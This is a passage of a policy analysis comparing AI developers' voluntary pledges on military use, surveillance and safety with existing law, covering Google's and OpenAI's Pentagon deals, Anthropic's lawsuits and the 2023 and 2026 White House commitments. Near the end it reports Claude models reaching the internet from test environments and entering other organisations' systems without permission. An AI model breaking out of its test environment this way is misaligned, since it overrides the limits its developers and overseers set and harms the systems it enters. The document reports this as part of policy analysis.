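Even if all these gaps closed, and every army obeyed international law and every company answered for breaches of it, the law would still not replace Google's weapons pledge. Humanitarian law limits how people kill one another in war, but it allows most weapons. An army may fire a guided missile at an enemy tank and kill the crew, and a company may lawfully design the guidance system. In 2018 Google pledged not to do such work.

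The pledge on surveillance raises a similar problem. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that current law allows American authorities to buy data about people from commercial brokers and combine it using AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. It is debatable whether such work would have violated "internationally accepted norms", since no agreed list of these exists. But under the old wording, Google could have turned it down without showing that anyone was breaking a law.

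| Excluded in 2018 | Nearest text in the 2025 Principles | What existing law forbids | What the change opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Develop AI where benefits substantially outweigh risks | Varies with the harm and the country | Little, since Google judged the balance before and still does |
| Weapons and technologies mainly for injuring people | None | Certain weapons, and unlawful attacks with any weapon | Work on lawful weapons |
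| Surveillance violating international norms | Oversight that should "align with" international law and human rights | Some surveillance, with large differences between countries | Surveillance that is lawful but violates those norms |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | The same line on oversight | Much of the conduct itself, though mainly by states | Less, if Google keeps the promise in its blog post |

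The appeal to international law is strongest for the last of these items, which already used the law as its standard. Even there, Google gave up a promise about its own conduct and relied on legal duties that fall mostly on its customers.

### What the critics objected to

Human rights and civil liberties groups condemned the change, but some objected to replacing the prohibitions with an appeal to law and others to the work that had been prohibited. In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch focuses on the wording, objecting that Google replaced explicit prohibitions with a promise to "align with" human rights "without explaining how". It sees this as proof that voluntary guidelines cannot substitute for enforceable law. It slightly overstates what Google gave up, because it describes a ban on AI whose primary purpose is surveillance, while Google's list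 covered only surveillance that violated international norms.

Human Rights Watch also concedes that nobody knows how closely Google followed the old list, but adds that employees could at least cite it when they objected to a project. It is far easier for an employee to show that a product is a weapon than to show that Google's due diligence fails to align with international law.

The centre at NYU Stern calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". It also argues that today's AI models may be too complex and unreliable to satisfy international law's rules on distinguishing civilians and limiting harm to them. An army using Google's software could then break the law while trying to obey it. The centre accepts that Google wants to stay competitive, and asks the company to justify the change and set out the safeguards it will use.

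Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) lists products that Google could now sell, including mass surveillance tools, software that generates targets faster, and drones for semi-automated "signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern. Governments have defended several of these practices as lawful, so a company that promised only to follow the law might well agree to supply products for them. Amnesty wants Google to restore the ban and states to pass binding rules.

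The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) mostly objects to military and surveillance work itself. It argues that people mistakenly targeted by an error-prone system will take little comfort in knowing that a democracy operated it. Better legal safeguards would answer only part of this moral objection. EFF also brings up Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Google took on that work while the 2018 list was in force, which is some evidence that the list restrained the company less than its wording suggests.

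The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) treats the change as a broken promise. The center, which campaigns for privacy, complains of vague language and points out that Google acted shortly after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. This timing is relevant to the appeal to law because the US government was withdrawing some of its rules when Google dropped its own limits.

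### Whether elected governments should draw the line

The best defence of Google's decision is that a company should not decide which lawful weapons a democracy may have. Voters can remove a government, and legislatures and courts can restrain it, but almost nobody outside Google has any say in who runs the company. A supplier that could block military operations it disliked would have power over national defence that most people would not want a business to have. This argument does not depend on the law covering everything the list did.

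Refusing the work may also achieve little if another company takes the contract anyway, since Google's pledge would then do more to ease its employees' consciences than to protect civilians. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Project Maven continued after Google withdrew and that Palantir now sells it.

These are serious arguments, although the one about power doesn't quite fit Google's old list. Google had declined to design weapons, which left the government free to make them or buy them elsewhere. Businesses often turn down lawful work, and a printer who won't produce cigarette advertisements is not overruling the legislature on tobacco. The argument applies much better to a supplier that accepts a military contract and then tries to control individual operations.

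The defence also assumes that governments are setting limits, but the United States has set few so far. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI when Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. The people most exposed to American weapons and foreign surveillance also generally can't vote in American elections.

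Someone who believes in democratic control could accept all this and still reasonably want Congress to set the rules. That view about who should decide does not show that existing law already prohibits what Google used to rule out, and it is no reason for Google to stay silent about uses it would refuse.

### What Google has supplied to the Pentagon since

Google's military business grew quickly after February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that by May 2025 Google was authorised to run secret Pentagon workloads on its cloud systems, and said that customers could use its Gemini models at the secret and top-secret levels. In July the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

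Google's contract is worth up to $200 million, but the government committed just under $2 million at the outset, according to the award notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The notice describes the task as building prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In them, the four companies agreed to build tools to improve "military advantage" and military decision-making, with applications ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat.

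Much of what followed was office work, and the 2018 list would have allowed nearly all of it. The Defense Logistics Agency signed a $48 million contract for Google's cloud services in September 2025, The American Conservative reported. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to AI models. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reports that daily use reached nearly half the department's workforce by June 2026, after it added Gemini and clarified its rules. Staff use the platform for tasks such as writing job descriptions and reports to Congress. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini at the end of August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

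The April 2026 agreement, by contrast, lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed it on 27 April as an amendment to an existing contract. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson who described the company's government work in terms of logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of infrastructure, but the agreement's wording allows far more uses than these.

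During the negotiations, Google had proposed additional language to limit some uses, according to Woo, a reporter at The Information. In the resulting text, as quoted by The Next Web, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," mass surveillance within the United States, or autonomous weapons and target selection "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is narrower than the old list because it doesn't mention weapons that people operate or surveillance of foreigners, which the old list's reference to international norms had covered.

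The sentence may not be enforceable. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the wording only signals that such uses would be unwelcome, and that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it, according to The Decoder. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between identifying a target and firing at it. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, and accepted that it has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Bullock told Nolan that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Other developers, including OpenAI, have also signed lawful-use clauses, but experts told Nolan that Google's terms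 looked more permissive.

The safest reading of the 2018 list is that Google could have sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model but would have had to exclude its use in targeting. Google could argue that the list wouldn't have ruled out this deal, because Gemini's principal purpose is not to hurt anyone. But the list also covered a technology's "implementation", and a model that the military has built into its targeting does directly facilitate injury. The agreement allows that use, subject to oversight that the Pentagon itself would judge. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that models like Gemini are, for now, too large and slow to run on something like a drone, but was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

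Around 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before Google concluded it, and the number later reached about a thousand. They argued that Google could not know how the military used its models on classified networks, so it could avoid contributing to serious harm only by refusing all classified work. This is a particular problem for the 2025 Principles because oversight, due diligence and feedback all require information, and a company has little when its customer works in secret.

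In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Google's old list of banned uses would probably have kept it from entering. The withdrawal suggests that Google's internal reviews can matter even without a published ban, but Google made no public promise to stay out of similar competitions in the future.

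Some employees no longer trust those reviews. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June 2026. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left the same month.

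Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles. The documents Biddle obtained on Google's July 2025 agreement contain no section on oversight. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement does have one, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept is still waiting for the documents on Google's classified work, which may include an oversight section. Google's main chance to apply its Principles comes before it signs a contract, unless those documents give it more control than the terms already reported.

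## Limits on military use replaced by general principles and existing law

OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in January 2024, a year before Google dropped its list of excluded uses. At first OpenAI relied on a general rule against harming people. In a 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it relied largely on American law, supplemented by contract terms and technical controls. That law is more specific than the international principles Google invoked, and American courts can enforce some of it. But it permits much of what opponents of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons fear, and the executive branch can rewrite parts of it on its own.

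### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including weapons development and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that OpenAI made the change without announcing it, as part of a larger rewrite that the company said would make the page clearer and more readable.

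OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that people could easily remember and apply, and that "Don't harm others" was relevant in many contexts. He added that nobody, including a military, was allowed to use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. But he declined to say whether the rule against harm excluded all military use.

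Felix later gave a different reason. OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had not been clear whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such projects. This undercuts the claim that the general rule covered the same uses, because OpenAI changed the policy partly to accept work that the old one might have excluded. The DARPA project was easy to defend, since it aimed to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, but OpenAI could have allowed it by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity.

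| Use | Policy until 10 January 2024 | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, procurement and logistics for armed forces | Prohibited | Permitted |
| Cybersecurity tools for a military agency | Prohibited on a plain reading, though OpenAI called this unclear | Permitted |
| Intelligence analysis that supports combat | Prohibited | Unclear, because OpenAI would not say how far the rule against harm extends |
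| Developing weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Using weapons, injuring people or destroying property | Prohibited as military activity or as a high risk of physical harm | Prohibited in explicit terms |

Two of the experts who reviewed the change for The Intercept identified gaps in the general rule. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons, narrowly defined. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to separate a weapon from the command and control systems around it. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use, objected that the new policy emphasised compliance with the law over safety. She pointed out that much of warfare is lawful, and that a model that makes things up could cause civilian casualties in a lawful operation.

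The old ban may have restrained little in practice. In 2023, OpenAI was unwilling to say whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military personnel already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Still, an employee or journalist could have cited the ban against any military contract, while the new rule gave them grounds to object only to the more violent ones.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. The purpose was defensive, but bringing down a drone destroys property, and Felix had listed property destruction among the prohibited uses. In 2025, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract alongside Google, Anthropic and xAI.

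### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. This provision removes the supplier's own restrictions and leaves the law as the only limit. According to an analysis on longform.social, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government, was separately moving to adopt the same standard.

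The order led to a confrontation with Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In talks that began in autumn 2025, Anthropic agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

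Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

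Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. OpenAI said the deal preserved the limits Anthropic had wanted.

### What OpenAI left to the law and what it added

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), about its contract with the Pentagon, sets out three "red lines": no use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI states these red lines without conditions, but the contract clauses it published with them include conditions.

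The clauses let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". A model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and it may not make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules. The weapons restriction therefore doesn't require human control of a particular weapon unless one of those rules already does.

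On surveillance, the original text required the Pentagon to follow a list of existing laws when handling private information. It also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", so the same laws determined what counted as unconstrained. The clauses also excluded domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits the military to take part.

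These terms allow much more than OpenAI had accepted in 2024, when Felix said that militaries could not use the technology to use weapons or injure others. The contract allows all lawful purposes, with an exception for some autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if that prohibition still applied to the Pentagon. OpenAI therefore appears to hold the Pentagon to the limits of the law rather than to the general rule that replaced the military ban.

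The Intercept (2026) reported that the vague wording drew widespread criticism, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. One bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other specifies that this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring of them, including with personal data that the government has bought.

The added text is an improvement because it names a practice that the original list of laws did not clearly exclude. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out information about Americans that the Pentagon gathers by accident while looking for something else, and the text doesn't protect foreigners. OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the system without a new agreement. That assurance does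 not appear in the clauses OpenAI quoted, so outsiders can't tell whether it is contractually binding.

OpenAI added technical controls as well. It runs the models on cloud servers rather than on military devices. It operates its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that look for prohibited uses), and has full discretion over it. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are involved too. Google, by comparison, agreed two months later to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

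### What the cited laws permit

OpenAI wrote in February that existing laws "heavily restrict" domestic surveillance by the Pentagon. These laws restrict it mostly by regulating how the government obtains information. They are much less strict about what the government does with information it can obtain freely.

| Law or policy | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
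| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures, with a warrant often necessary | Buying data on the open market, in the government's view | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts interpret it |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Wiretapping and similar surveillance inside the country for intelligence purposes without a court order | Buying data, and collecting foreigners' communications abroad, including those with Americans | Congress |
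| National Security Act of 1947 | Police and internal security functions for the CIA | Most of what the Pentagon does with data about Americans | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Collecting information about Americans outside procedures that the Attorney General has approved | Collecting publicly available information | The president |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Using the armed forces to enforce civilian law | Passing information to the police, and exceptions such as the Insurrection Act | Congress, though the president can invoke the Insurrection Act |
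| Directive 3000.09 | Fielding autonomous weapons without testing and, for most types, a senior review | Autonomous weapons that pass | The Pentagon |

Commercial data is the clearest gap. Phone apps record where people go, and brokers sell the records to anyone who pays. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling applied to data it could buy. The Pentagon's rules under Executive Order 12333 count information as publicly available if the public can buy it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but it did not become law.

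Suppose an analyst buys the location records of every phone at a series of protests and asks a model to work out who attended, where they live and whom they meet. None of the laws cited in the original clauses plainly forbids this if the analyst can state a foreign intelligence purpose. A human team would need months to do it for a large crowd, a practical limit on surveillance that AI removes. The March amendment to the contract would forbid it, at least if the analyst meant to track Americans, so the contract is stricter than the law on this point.

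OpenAI says that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it. The Pentagon may well have been sincere, but the assurance depends on what the Pentagon counts as surveillance. In everyday English the word covers the analyst's project, but a government lawyer could argue that analysing records anyone may buy is not surveillance.

A law that clearly applies may still be hard to enforce. Someone who wants to challenge secret surveillance in court usually has to show that it affected them, which is difficult because the surveillance is secret. A supplier with access to the system could therefore be a useful additional check.

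### Directive 3000.09 and autonomous weapons

No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, so the Pentagon's policy on them, Directive 3000.09, matters more to OpenAI's agreement than any statute. The contract cites the version of 25 January 2023, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive does not prohibit these weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is different from having a person approve each target. A commander who decides when and where to launch a weapon, knowing how it will choose its targets, may meet this requirement. Senior officials must review most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including certain supervised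 systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

OpenAI's clause prohibits a model from independently directing an autonomous weapon only where some rule "requires human control". If the Pentagon approves a weapon that picks its own targets, it has presumably concluded that no rule requires a person to control that step. In that case, the clause would not clearly stop an OpenAI model from directing the weapon. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions. This is valuable, but the Pentagon is responsible for the testing and decides whether the weapon has passed.

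The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its systems. The published clauses only partly support this, because the sentence about testing gives a date for the directive, but the condition about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes apply. Even if the contract does freeze the 2023 directive, it would preserve the directive's permissions as well as its restrictions.

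### Whether OpenAI could detect a breach and act on it

OpenAI's strongest argument is that its technical controls make its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's were. The findings of the district court in California support the comparison. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores recorded by a monitoring tool, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its two restrictions were promises by the customer that the company had no way to check. OpenAI, by contrast, runs the system that processes the requests.

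But access to the requests does not always reveal their purpose. A classifier can flag a prompt that asks for a list of protesters' home addresses. A request to match two tables of numbered records is harder to flag, because the prompt may not show whose records they are or how the Pentagon got them. OpenAI's cleared staff can ask but may not receive an answer, and the public cannot learn what they found.

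OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons are impossible under the agreement because they would need a model on the device. This holds for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. It is less convincing for a system in which a model in a data centre selects targets and sends the coordinates to self-guided missiles. Such a system might be slower and easier to disrupt, but it would still attack without a human decision. Keeping the model in a data centre would not prevent this, so the contract and the safety stack would have to.

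OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, as with any other contract. It could not invoke that right over a use it disliked but the terms permitted. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that a company could be harmed for enforcing a limit against it. OpenAI told the government that it opposed that treatment and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company.

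### Anthropic's case for limits beyond the law

Anthropic had a separate argument for each of its two restrictions, and only the one about surveillance concerned gaps in the law. It wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the district court in California. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei gave the example of records about Americans' movements and web browsing that the government can buy without a warrant. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI's March amendment would not address this second concern, because it covers only intentional surveillance.

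Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals reflected how the models behave and fail, and did not question the department's expertise in running operations. A manufacturer might similarly refuse to certify an engine for a particular aircraft, even if installing it were legal. Anthropic presented this as a judgement about current technology, and the argument would weaken as models improve.

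Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to particular operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was not the right one.

### The government's case against supplier limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) summarised the opposing view that the Pentagon, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who handled the negotiations, objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

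The best evidence for the government is Michael's claim that Anthropic's leaders, during talks in December 2025, said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company's approval, and if his account is accurate, the arrangement would have given Anthropic a role in individual operations as well as a fixed restriction on use. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

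The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, made a broader argument in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* contends that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

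Any army should take that risk seriously, but it is an argument for choosing suppliers carefully. When both sides know a restriction in advance, the Pentagon can plan around it or buy elsewhere. The argument also applies at least as strongly to OpenAI, which can change its classifiers while the Pentagon is using them, whereas Anthropic could not change a model after delivery.

The government's case is about who should set limits, which is a separate question from whether existing law already sets them, as it was with Google's weapons pledge. The Pentagon did not consistently hold that a supplier may add no limits beyond the law. Three days after punishing Anthropic, it had accepted OpenAI's restriction on commercial data. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

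### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026 because Hegseth had used two different statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. The courts have so far reached opposite results.

Judge Lin of the district court in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the Justice Department moved to appeal, Tillman reported in *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what the statute allowed. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it relied mainly on a loss of trust in the company. Judge Lin also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's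 freedom to choose another supplier.

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Retired military officers, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, after weighing a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

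On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered authorised. The decision allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar Anthropic's products from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

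Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for basing key parts of the ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it.

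Neither court had to decide whether existing law does what Anthropic's two restrictions did. But the litigation will affect whether developers can use contracts to fill gaps in the law. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that insists on a limit beyond the law risks losing both the contract in question and its place in other contractors' military work.

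## Older pledges said to survive in newer documents

A pledge's supposed replacement may be a different kind of document, such as a usage policy or a statute, or a newer document of the same kind, such as a revised safety framework or a new set of voluntary commitments. It is easier to believe that the pledge survives in a document of the same kind, because the two often share an author and a purpose. The newer document may bind the developer, but it may also only recommend what the developer used to promise, or set a minimum that the old promise exceeded.

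### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to have staff and outside experts test major new models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to publish a report on every significant release. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, prioritise research on societal harms such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

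Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. The examples given of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so on a natural reading every leading model since then is covered.

The companies set no end date, but wrote that they intended to keep these promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" took effect. This clause is unusual because it specifies in advance when a company may say that law has replaced its promises. Neither a new pledge nor a bill that has yet to pass meets this condition. The clause's verb is weak, however, because "intend" ranks below "will" on Zhu's scale for strength of obligation.

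### Whether regulation has met the condition

Congress has not passed a law that would satisfy the clause. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. The parties probably had federal law in mind, because the White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. But the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, so a company could point to regulations in California and the European Union.

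EU and California rules cover a good part of the older pledges, including tests for biological and cyber risks (the EU Code), public reporting (SB 53) and the marking of AI-generated content (California's SB 942). They cover societal harms such as discrimination much less well. Discrimination is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, nor is it one of the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to assess.

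The last of the eight commitments makes the condition hard to apply. No legislature is likely to order AI companies to work on cancer, so if the law had to match every commitment, the package might never expire. If each commitment instead lapsed once a law covered it, the one on marking content may already have lapsed for companies subject to SB 942. The clause refers to the commitments together, which favours treating them as a package, although "substantially" allows some gaps. Existing law does not cover the commitments on discrimination and societal risk, which seems too large a gap, so a company that relied on the clause today would have a weak case.

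The change of president didn't end the commitments either. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on AI safety, but the companies had made the 2023 commitments themselves, and the clause contains no exception for a new administration.

### Anthropic's transparency page

In March 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, noticed the removal. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour the commitments. Anthropic also said its other published material reflected them.

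Deleting the text could not cancel the commitments, because they were also in a White House document that Anthropic could not edit. But the company's own acknowledgement of them was no longer where readers would naturally look for it. The claim that other material reflected the commitments is still worth checking, which is fairly easy to do on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments that the company last updated in July 2026.

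| 2023 commitment | What Anthropic describes on its hub |
|---|---|
| Red-team major releases, with outside experts | Internal and external red-teaming among the techniques it "may employ", and "thorough testing" before release |
| Share information about risks | Membership of an industry forum, and work with British and American government testers |
| Protect unreleased weights | Controls that need two people, and checks on each user's access |
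| Reward people who report flaws | Bounty programmes for security weaknesses |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Following work on watermarking, and preparing to meet legal deadlines |
| Report on every significant release | A model report with each new model family |
| Research societal risks | Studies of discrimination, emotional effects and political even-handedness |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Several programmes, including a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation |

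Anthropic's claim is largely accurate about the subjects covered. The entry on marking content seems limited, but the 2023 commitment had little to apply to, because Claude produces text and synthetic speech, and the commitment exempted the default voices of AI assistants. The entry on red-teaming is more clearly weaker than the original commitment. In 2023 the companies committed to red-teaming all major releases in scope, whereas "may employ" leaves Anthropic free to choose other methods.

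Describing a practice is also different from promising to continue it. Zhu counts present-tense statements in a safety framework as commitments of the firmest kind, but the hub is a progress report. Anthropic presents the hub as an account of how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, so its value depends on readers knowing what those commitments are. Under most headings Anthropic lists related commitments, such as a G7 code of conduct and pledges made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These lists include a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse but not the eight commitments of 2023. As a result, the entry on stolen weights describes what Anthropic does about them but doesn't mention that it once promised the White House to do it.

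Anthropic now offers archived copies of the page for each half-year since January 2025. That should make it easier for outsiders to spot future deletions without a watchdog's help.

### The 2026 Joint Commitment

The obvious successor to the 2023 commitments is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump signed with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026. Microsoft had joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign this one. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

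The two-page text describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
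2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on what they find.

The passage on hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own. The newer document improves on the old one in this respect. The old one contained a request that companies test whether models could help with cyberattacks, but it had no specific provision for a model that broke into systems during its own testing.

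| Point | 2023 commitments | 2026 Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| When the company checks a model | Red-teaming for each major public release | Monitoring throughout training and deployment |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as discrimination | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, alignment, and unintended hacking |
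| Outside scrutiny | Experts help look for dangers in the model | An auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work |
| Board | No specific role | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Disclosure | A public report on every significant release | Reports to the board committee |
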